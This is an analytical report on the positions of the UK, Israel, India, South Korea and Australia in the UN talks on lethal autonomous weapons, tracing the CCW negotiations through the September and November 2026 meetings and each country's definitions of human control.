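# The UK, Israel, India, South Korea and Australia on banning autonomous weapons

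## What is being negotiated, and where the talks stand

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them "killer robots". Many governments want a treaty on them. The United Kingdom, Israel, India, South Korea and Australia all have advanced armed forces and say that humans will stay in control of their weapons, but they have resisted such a treaty or held back from it. The United States and Russia also oppose one, but this report discusses them only where their actions shaped the outcome.

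Remotely piloted drones and software that suggests targets are often confused with autonomous weapons. A drone's pilot may sit thousands of kilometres away but still picks the target and fires. Software that only suggests targets leaves the decision to an officer, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. Neither fits the definition, but a drone becomes an autonomous weapon if its pilot flies it to an area and then lets the software choose what to hit. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza are semi-autonomous, with humans still controlling them from a distance. Activists say drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few places, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but no army has fielded them widely.

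### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be a new CCW protocol.

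A protocol legally binds the states that join it, whereas a government can endorse a declaration or guidelines and later ignore them without breaking the law. The parties have already adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, and much of the diplomacy since then has been about whether to go further.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a decision fails if any party objects. Russia can block a protocol alone, and so could India or Israel. The argument for accepting this is that the military powers take part. Singapore's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a binding treaty without the states that build and operate these weapons would hardly be effective, according to the automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That worry is fair, but a forum that needs those states' consent will tend to produce only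 what they are willing to accept.

The parties held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and since 2017 they have worked through a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the group's yearly reports. In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". The last four words made the work possible because a government that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while Türkiye could take part and still insist that the work was not a step towards a binding instrument. Over the next three years the group met formally for 30 days under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a single "rolling text".

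### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most treaty supporters want a two-tier approach rather than a complete ban. It would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the others. Air defence shows why the second tier exists. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate described incoming threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Few governments want to give up a defence against such threats.

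The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, gives a good idea of what the two tiers would contain. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that armed forces cannot otherwise use in line with international humanitarian law. That law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The draft also prohibited using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

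For everything else the draft asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system may carry out by itself
- no significant change to the mission by the system without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself

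The first tier mostly restated existing law, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use. The new provisions were in the list, which the draft said states "should" follow. So even the fuller text placed weaker demands on a reluctant government than the word "ban" suggests. Some campaigners wanted more. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that the prohibitions should extend to autonomous weapons that target people, though the organization was willing to leave this to later negotiations.

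### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, though the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th. The elements have no legal status of their own. The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse them and decide, again by consensus, how to continue.

For the first time, the parties have agreed on how to characterize the weapons under discussion. The December draft described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under that draft, a weapon still counted if a human had set the parameters of the target, or if a particular use killed nobody. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) called the August draft's version essential and urged states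 not to narrow it.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the paragraph, which is recorded in the United Nations transcript of the session. The test is what a system "is capable of", regardless of its main function or its designers' purpose, so a manufacturer can't take a weapon out of the category by calling it something else. If personnel name a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. The text treats a "specific group of targets" differently, and the chair's example was a particular formation that the personnel themselves have identified. This implies that a weapon sent against that formation may fall outside the characterization even if it makes the final selection. This exception could be large, depending on how loosely an army identifies its formations.

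The sharpest argument over wording was about the human role. In the final week the chair replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modified "control". Human Rights Watch had asked for the opposite. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because people could easily read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control while the system operates. The British delegate also supported it, arguing that human control is only one of the controls that keep a weapon lawful.

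The ICRC's delegate agreed with the other side that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said humans must control its effects in a specific attack. The ICRC considers limits on targets, area and time a minimum for every autonomous weapon, whereas Canada's delegate did not regard the listed measures as existing or cumulative obligations. According to Italy, the adopted text recognises control that humans exercise "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard. A state can therefore accept the text and still exercise human control through the weapon's design and the mission's planning, with nobody watching when the weapon strikes.

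Other provisions were deleted entirely. The chair explained one deletion on 3 September, in another session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" in a paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so the chair deleted the paragraph. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. More cuts followed before the adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States in particular.

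| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition, according to Brazil |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph on manufacturing removed |
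| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |

Brazil's delegate also complained that the group had dropped the need for reliability, predictability and traceability, which the delegate said "all the previous versions" had contained. The December draft doesn't use those words, but the text under discussion at the start of the final week did, and Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep them. The loss matters because engineers can test these properties before anyone deploys a weapon. France listed further gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

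Delegations disagree on whether the report keeps the two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations. France and Spain said it does, whereas Cuba regretted its absence. Brazil said the prohibitions are still there but diluted, which seems the most accurate description.

### How many states want to go further

By 4 September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. The count comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors government positions for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The organisation also counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general, including some that are not parties to the CCW.

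The 76 governments endorsed versions of the text that circulated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the last cuts weakened it. Several of them, including Austria and Brazil, said afterwards that the weaker version was still acceptable as a starting point.

The UK, Israel, India, South Korea and Australia each spoke at least five times at the expert group's session in March 2026. By the last morning of the September session, only South Korea, Russia and the United States had spoken ten times or more. At the preparatory meeting a week later, the UK called for a new mandate that "builds on the results", South Korea spoke of "future discussions" and India wanted time to "continue deliberations". None of the three asked for treaty negotiations.

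No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2023 the UK, South Korea and Australia voted in favour, Israel abstained and India voted against. A vote in favour does not necessarily mean that a state supports a treaty, because the resolutions are not binding and the 2024 text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, reaffirms a principle few governments dispute, that states must not use weapons they cannot use lawfully. The 2025 resolution went somewhat further by calling on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", and 156 states supported it in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

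### The November conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, and the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. Around 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

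Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites Politico's reporting that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations carried on informally. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye had also resisted binding rules. They did not list India or Australia. This account is second-hand, comes from unnamed officials, and doesn't show how hard any of these governments pushed, but it fits what the UK and South Korea had said publicly in September.

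States reached the compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They will "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, and the expert group will report back in 2028. Some countries had refused the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni expects the work to address the two-tier question of which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, but it doesn't rule one out.

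Campaigners called the result watered down, and it was weaker than what they had asked for. It still goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, because the parties have now agreed to work on an instrument itself. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty accepted this in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. They will face the same difficulty in 2028, when any one of the 128 parties can again block agreement.

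## The United Kingdom: no intention to build them, no support for a ban

Since at least 2017, the British government has repeatedly said, in almost the same words, that it does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and "has no intention of developing them". Its definition of "fully autonomous" has changed, but under both the old and new definitions the UK could build many of the weapons under discussion in Geneva without breaking this promise.

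### The "higher-level intent" test

The older meaning comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a manual for commanders and planning staff. The ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which could then choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight. It called anything simpler "automated", meaning that the system followed predefined rules and someone who knew the rules could predict the result.

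Very little counted as autonomous under the ministry's definition. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, has an automatic mode for destroying incoming fire when a human would respond too late. A person sets the parameters beforehand, and the gun then detects and shoots at whatever falls within them. In that mode it fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the ministry classed it as automated because it doesn't understand a commander's intentions. A drone that searched a valley and attacked every tank it recognised would not have counted as autonomous either, for the same reason.

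The ministry wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all". So the UK gave up nothing by promising not to develop them. Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty and is named after the legal provision on weapons reviews, objected in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that such statements could look progressive without constraining British weapons development. Earlier that year, a House of Lords committee had complained that the British definition "hamstrings" attempts to agree on an international one, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. Ministers rejected calls to change the British definition.

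The manual did contain a firmer commitment that British weapons would always be under human control. The ministry thought a weapon in an automatic mode met this standard if a person had set the mode's parameters. But for long missions in complicated surroundings, it expected someone to supervise throughout, and it inferred that an armed system would need a two-way data link to its controllers, though not necessarily a continuous one. The ministry has since withdrawn the manual, and its 2022 annex on autonomous weapons contains nothing as specific.

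### The 2022 annex

That annex is in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI. The ministry dropped the test of whether a weapon understands intent. It was now concerned that AI might produce weapons that find and attack targets with no "context-appropriate human involvement", and it called this "not acceptable".

This was an improvement because the policy now applied to weapons that engineers could build. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed the change but complained that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything". The ministry had not mentioned limits on how long a weapon operates or over what area. It also had not required users to understand the target profile (the pattern of sensor data that triggers an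 attack) or said whether a machine may fire on people.

The campaigners also objected that the UK Ministry of Defence had not consulted anyone publicly. Its AI ethics panel included Richard Moyes, co-founder of Article 36, but the ministry said the panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, gave the government's first answer in September 2022. She told Parliament that officials were still working out the details of the concept and that more would follow, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary answers. The government gave a fuller explanation in 2024.

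### What the pledge excludes and permits

In its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the UK government repeated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". It added that no state should "develop or deploy such systems", by which it meant weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

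The pledge rules out weapons that few armed forces would openly want, namely those sent into battle without adequate testing, without trained users who understand their likely effects, or without a commander answerable for the result.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Government explained that humans are involved throughout a weapon's life. Officials test the weapon and train its operators, commanders set its parameters and monitor it, and investigators review what happened afterwards. The right mixture of these controls depends on the circumstances. A battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. A weapon can therefore find and attack a target with no human intervention after activation and still satisfy British policy, provided that the earlier controls were good enough.

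The UK's position is circular because it calls a weapon fully autonomous only if the human involvement is inadequate, so any weapon it approves falls outside the category by definition. The Ministry of Defence's internal rules, *JSP 936 Part 1*, make it unlikely that officials will reject an idea at the outset, because the ministry expects that developers could build or modify a system to ensure meaningful human control "whatever the underlying concept".

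The flexible standard still has a good argument for it. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make missile defences unworkable, and a weapon needs less human control over an empty stretch of sea than in a city. The UK also says that human involvement must amount to "meaningful human control" and satisfy humanitarian law, so a commander can't declare just any arrangement appropriate. The standard's weakness is that it sets no minimum requirements. The UK could adopt the ICRC's minimum limits on targets, area and time, and let context determine any further restrictions.

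The ministry and the armed forces decide what is appropriate. Goldie explained that serving military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre review each new weapon, and their assessment informs the instructions for its use. Commanders apply those instructions, and the ethics panel can only advise. In December 2023 a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, asked the government to show Parliament that its reviews work for weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to say what would trigger a new review. The request was modest, since outsiders need some way to check how a flexible standard is applied when the people applying it work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

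### The case against new law

The government sees "no gap" for a treaty to fill. It argues in its submission that humanitarian law regulates every weapon, whatever the technology. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and Article 82 requires them to make legal advisers available to commanders. Responsibility stays with states and people because the law does not allow anyone to transfer it to a machine. The government adds that autonomy could protect civilians by improving the timing of decisions and the evidence behind them.

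Weapons reviews are a serious safeguard for British weapons but a much weaker one against the weapons that worry the UK most. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty duty to do so binds only parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States, Israel or India. In its 2016 paper *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group Article 36 wrote that the UK appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new law, and that it had given no substantive reason for doing so.

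The most candid reasons the government has given since then are about rivals rather than law. The 2023 Lords committee had recommended an official definition of fully autonomous weapons, based on whether a system can choose and attack targets by itself after activation. The government refused in February 2024. It said that people tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some systems, which was "a threat to UK Defence interests" while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while pursuing irresponsible uses themselves. It also feared that a ban might cover a weapon capable of operating autonomously even if its users had disabled the autonomous functions.

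The worry about adversaries has some basis. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) point to a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. A treaty supporter could cite the same deaths as a reason for new rules.

This is also why the government calls the CCW's consensus rule "crucial". It wants any rules to apply to every country likely to develop these weapons, so it wants all of them to negotiate the rules. The position is coherent, but it makes British support depend on Russia's agreement, which may never come. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript.

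### The 2023 draft articles

The UK has rejected a ban, but it has also made proposals with other states. In March 2023 it sponsored the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The same six had proposed *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) a year earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) records that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them when they resubmitted the articles in 2024.

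The sponsors described autonomous weapons in almost the same words that the Lords committee later recommended. They said the description was only for the purposes of the draft, so the UK's refusal in February 2024 did not formally contradict it. Still, the similarity suggests that the UK objected to the consequences of a definition rather than its wording. In September 2026 the UK joined the consensus on a characterization based on what a system "is capable of", the feature it had complained about in 2024. That text has no legal status, which presumably made it easier to accept.

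Article 1 of the draft restates that international humanitarian law (IHL) prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon "incapable of being used in accordance with IHL". Like the first tier of the December 2025 draft, this adds very little on its own, because a state that relies on a generous reading of the existing rule can read the new one the same way. The sponsors also say in Article 7 that the draft creates no legal obligation.

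Humanitarian law mainly governs how armed forces fight, but the draft also covers how weapons are designed and developed. Under the draft, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. They may develop such weapons only if users will be able to anticipate and control the effects as the law requires. The draft calls for rigorous testing and legal reviews. It also asks developers to consider limits on targets, duration and area, and ways to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An inspector can check whether a ministry has taken these steps more easily than whether it has met a general duty to obey the law. But developers only have to consider the limits, and commanders may intend to strike "specific or potential targets", so no person needs to have chosen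 the particular object that the weapon hits.

The United States defended the proposal as a way to spell out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots found valuable suggestions in it but regretted that the sponsors avoided binding rules. The ICRC took a similar view of the expert group's work that spring. Its *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) said that non-binding prohibitions and limits could form the basis for new rules, but that these would have to be more specific and practical.

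The 2023 draft was stronger on design and development, and apparently on unpredictable effects, than the elements that all parties, including the UK and the United States, adopted in September 2026. One likely explanation is that the sponsors could accept more detail because Article 7 made the draft non-binding, while the 2026 elements might still become a treaty. A change of administration in Washington probably also mattered.

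### Labour and the question of a treaty

After Labour came to power in July 2024, Minor (2024), writing for Article 36 in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, urged the new government to back negotiations through the UN General Assembly. That September the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised that the UK would lead again. The speech did not change the policy. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that in October a defence minister answered a question about a treaty by citing the expert group's existing mandate, and that in May 2025, at talks in New York, the UK helped lead a joint statement calling the CCW the best opportunity for progress. Article 36 thinks the statement was meant to stop states from taking up the subject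 anywhere else.

On 5 September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft elements were ready for formal negotiations. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members signed the declaration, but the UK did not. The UK's absence is the strongest evidence in Article 36's case. The UK could not object to the forum, since the states were proposing to negotiate in the CCW itself, where Russia and the United States would take part and keep their vetoes. Signing also does not appear to have been reckless, since most of the NATO governments that signed have the same Russian threat in mind.

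In November 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the government supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, did not answer yes or no (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). He said that the CCW was the appropriate forum, that its consensus gave its conclusions the "most meaningful impact", and that the UK supported the 2023 mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. The United Kingdom (2025) took the same position in a working paper that month, which praised the chair's rolling text as the best basis for further discussion but did not mention a treaty.

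The UK's wish to let the experts finish first was reasonable, but it still did not ask for negotiations after they finished in September 2026. At the preparatory meeting a week later, its delegate wanted a way forward that "can command broad support" and would preserve the consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria's delegate spoke next and argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. Support for a treaty was already broad, with 130 states in favour, but a way forward that preserved the consensus would also need the approval of the few governments that opposed a treaty. By November, EU diplomats were counting the UK among those resisting binding rules.

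### "Out of the loop"

While British diplomats held this line, a minister raised the possibility of weapons that choose targets without human approval. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, spoke to Charles Clover for the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, published in late May 2026. "I always say there must be a human in the loop," he said, but added that "you must have the ability to take the human out of the loop" if necessary, because adversaries would not care about having one.

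Carns argued for an option in exceptional circumstances. Some officials wanted to go further and make human involvement optional, the newspaper reported, which would break with the 2022 policy. Carns insisted that his own view was consistent with that policy, and he seems to have been right, because the UK has promised appropriate human involvement, which need not mean that a person approves each target. He noted that some British missiles could already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". International lawyers told the Financial Times that no UK commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. But one, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that removing them could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility and civilian protection.

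The question will become more pressing as the equipment arrives. The government's investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson. In August 2026 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The British Army is also developing Asgard, which uses AI to find and attack targets more quickly and currently keeps a human in the loop. Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* cites a report in The i Paper that Asgard could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed. Even without that person, Asgard would be "fully autonomous" in the British sense only if the ministry concluded that the remaining human involvement was no longer appropriate.

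## Israel, India, South Korea and Australia

Israel, India, South Korea and Australia broadly share the British view that the human role in an attack can vary with the weapon and the setting. All four want to keep the talks in the CCW. But their reasons for holding back from a treaty are quite different, and so are the weapons they want to protect from a ban.

### Israel

Israel accepts that people should exercise judgment over the use of weapons, but it denies that the law requires human control. In its reply for the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, Israel wrote that human control is "not an end in and of itself". It said control may help an army meet its legal duties in some situations, while other means may do so in others. Israel has not set a minimum, and its 2019 statement *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies* listed the right type and level of human judgment among the questions on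 which states still disagreed.

Israel's legal reasoning starts by separating the rules of humanitarian law, such as bans on particular weapons and the rules on targeting, from control, predictability and reliability, which it regards as practical matters or as ideas from other fields of law. It thinks prohibitions based on these three concepts would cause legal and practical trouble. It also objects to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, without considering where an army intends to use it and what people contribute.

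This is mostly right as a description of existing law, and the ICRC's delegate conceded part of it in September 2026. But it's a weak argument against a treaty, since a treaty would be meant to add requirements that the law doesn't yet contain. Predictability is also hard to dismiss as a side issue, because a commander who can't roughly foresee what a weapon will hit can't judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

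Israel says existing law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons, and that autonomy can help armies comply with it and so serve humanitarian ends, though its reply gives no example. In September 2026 it stressed that the expert group's report does not prejudge the nature of any outcome, and in November it openly opposed binding rules. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, counted it among only about a dozen opponents (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

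Israel has for decades made an autonomous weapon called Harpy, built by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries. Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. A crew launches it towards enemy air defences, where it searches for radar signals. When a signal matches a type stored in its memory, it dives at the source and explodes without anyone approving the attack.

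Harpy, a weapon that homes in on radars, gives some support to Israel's humanitarian claim. Military radars are easier to tell from civilian objects than fighters are from civilians, and attacking a radar with Harpy may do less damage than a bombing raid, although Harpy can't detect whether civilians are nearby.

The company's later Harop carries a camera and a data link. An operator watches the video, chooses the target and can call off the dive. The weapon can still search for a long time with a person involved in the attack, though an enemy may be able to jam the link. Even Harpy could probably be used under the kind of limits the ICRC wants on targets, area and time, because it attacks only radars and runs out of fuel within hours. Israel may have less to lose from such limits than its opposition suggests.

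Israel's war in Gaza has exposed a different weakness, in human review. Masaar's *Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes two Israeli AI systems, one that lists buildings to attack and another that tracks individuals to their family homes. These are not autonomous weapons, because people still decide on the strikes. But in April 2024, anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by a third system, Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that analysts must verify each target independently. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the officers were right, human approval of those strikes was little more than a formality.

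### India

India used to argue that a treaty would be premature, and it voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in November 2025, when it acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns (India, 2025).

India set out its position most fully in *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for the expert group dated 16 May 2025. It called human judgement and oversight "essential" and said they may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. It supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. This is a version of the two-tier approach, and in September 2026 India's ambassador welcomed the expert group's elements because they were built around that approach.

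The difficulty is in how much India would leave out. Its paper asked for any framework to:

- cover only lethal weapons designed for use against humans
- exclude weapons already in use if a human approves each attack or supervises and can intervene
- exclude uncrewed vehicles
- leave each state to implement the regulations according to its own "national policies and requirements"

The paper's technical safeguards, such as automatic deactivation and robust testing, would be voluntary. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, accordingly describes India as a champion of "flexible, voluntary commitments".

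India concentrates on weapons that target people because it sees the hardest legal and ethical questions as coming from letting machines make life-and-death decisions. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC worry about the same weapons but want to prohibit them. India would prohibit only the fully autonomous ones that cannot be used lawfully, and it would leave weapons aimed at objects unregulated.

That exemption would cover Harpy, which India has bought from Israel along with Harop. *India's integration of autonomous weapons raises complex legal, ethical and security issues*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The Nation, lists Harpy among India's weapons and accuses India of using the Geneva talks to avoid regulation. The article is partisan, and it also lists a drone that a pilot flies remotely. But its criticism is reasonable in Harpy's case, because India's proposed rules would exempt a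 weapon that attacks without human approval simply because its target is a radar.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. India said it had struck Pakistani air-defence radars, and Pakistan said it had shot down more than two dozen Harop loitering munitions. India's paper for the expert group followed about a week later. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, India's ambassador told the other parties that they "inhabit different security realities", according to the United Nations transcript. He did not mention Pakistan, but India has an obvious interest in how broadly a treaty defines loitering munitions, having just used them against a nuclear-armed neighbour.

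The ambassador also said that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" and that rules should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses. India considers technology "value-neutral" and would regulate only a weapon's use and effects. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries restricted its access to technology with both civilian and military uses, and Indian governments have been suspicious of such controls ever since.

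India wants the expert group to have enough time to deliberate further, partly because the technology is changing quickly, and wants the group to let states compare how they apply the elements they have agreed. It opposes "parallel mandates" or parallel sets of rules. It seems to fear that other states will write a treaty elsewhere, without India's consent, and then treat it as the standard. India has been through this with landmines. It belongs to the CCW's mine protocol, which it praises for allowing for the defence needs of states with long borders, but has stayed out of the separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. So its objection to parallel forums is sincere, but it also protects India's veto.

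### South Korea

South Korea expressed doubts about autonomous weapons early in the talks. Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted the South Korean government's worries about "the risk of malfunctioning, potential accountability gap, and ethical concerns" if humans were out of the loop. The campaign group was asking about a research centre that KAIST, a South Korean university, had opened with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. KAIST's president then promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control, and foreign researchers called off a boycott.

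South Korea has participated actively since then and co-sponsored the non-binding draft articles of 2023, but it is more guarded about a binding instrument. In November 2025, after more than 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate, the Republic of Korea (2025) urged the parties to fulfil the expert group's mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". In September 2026 its delegate stressed "the importance of bringing all major states into the process" so that the work would be practical, effective and unified.

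Like the UK's attachment to consensus, this makes South Korea's support depend on the most reluctant governments. Even if every major power joined a new protocol, it would not bind North Korea, South Korea's most pressing military problem, because North Korea is not a party to the CCW.

South Korea's November 2025 paper condemns Russia's invasion of Ukraine and does not mention North Korea, but the border with the North is probably the main reason for South Korea's caution. North Korea has one of the world's largest armies and keeps artillery within range of Seoul, while South Korea's own army is shrinking because fewer young men reach conscription age each year. This makes machines that can watch the border attractive to South Korea.

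The best-known example is the SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s. South Korea tested it in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea in 2010. It uses cameras and heat sensors to detect people, can ask them for a password, and carries a machine gun. Press reports and academic articles have described a mode in which it could fire by itself. The manufacturer denied this and said a human operator had to give the order to fire.

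The public record does not settle the dispute, which matters more now than in 2010. Under the characterization the parties adopted in September 2026, the gun would count as autonomous if it had such a mode, even if soldiers never switched it on. The mode would still be dangerous in the demilitarized zone, which few civilians enter, because a defector walking south could look much like an infiltrator on a heat sensor.

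South Korea has put a lot of its diplomatic effort into military AI more broadly. It organized the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with the Netherlands in The Hague in February 2023, and hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. The Australian Mission to the United Nations noted the following month that over 60 states, including Australia, had supported the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action. The blueprint is not binding. Spain hosted a third summit in early 2026.

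South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024) that a committee of the UN General Assembly had adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI that November. When the UN asked for views under the resolution, South Korea confined its answer to areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". This is consistent with its warnings against splitting the work on autonomous weapons between forums. It also means that South Korea, which leads on voluntary commitments, waits for others on commitments that might become law.

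### Australia

In a statement to the CCW's parties, apparently from 2018, Australia said that uncontrolled or unpredictable weapons "have no military utility" and called a ban "premature at this stage" (Australian Mission in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). Armies have good reason to distrust weapons they can't predict, but an army under pressure may accept some unpredictability in return for speed, or because the enemy is jamming its communications.

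Australia submitted a paper explaining its "system of control" to the expert group in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. Like the UK, Australia applies control throughout a weapon's life, from design, testing and legal review to training and the commander's orders. Each stage is meant to narrow what can happen at the next.

Australia's system has a practical advantage over general promises of human control, because an auditor could check who signed off on what at each stage. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) observes that policies on military AI generally lack a structure connecting broad principles to performance measures, and treats Australia's system as an attempt to supply one. The weakness is that good work at an early stage can apparently make up for having nobody involved at the end. Testers can't foresee everything, and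 if a school bus drives into the target area after launch, only someone still watching, or a weapon that can recognize the bus, can prevent the attack.

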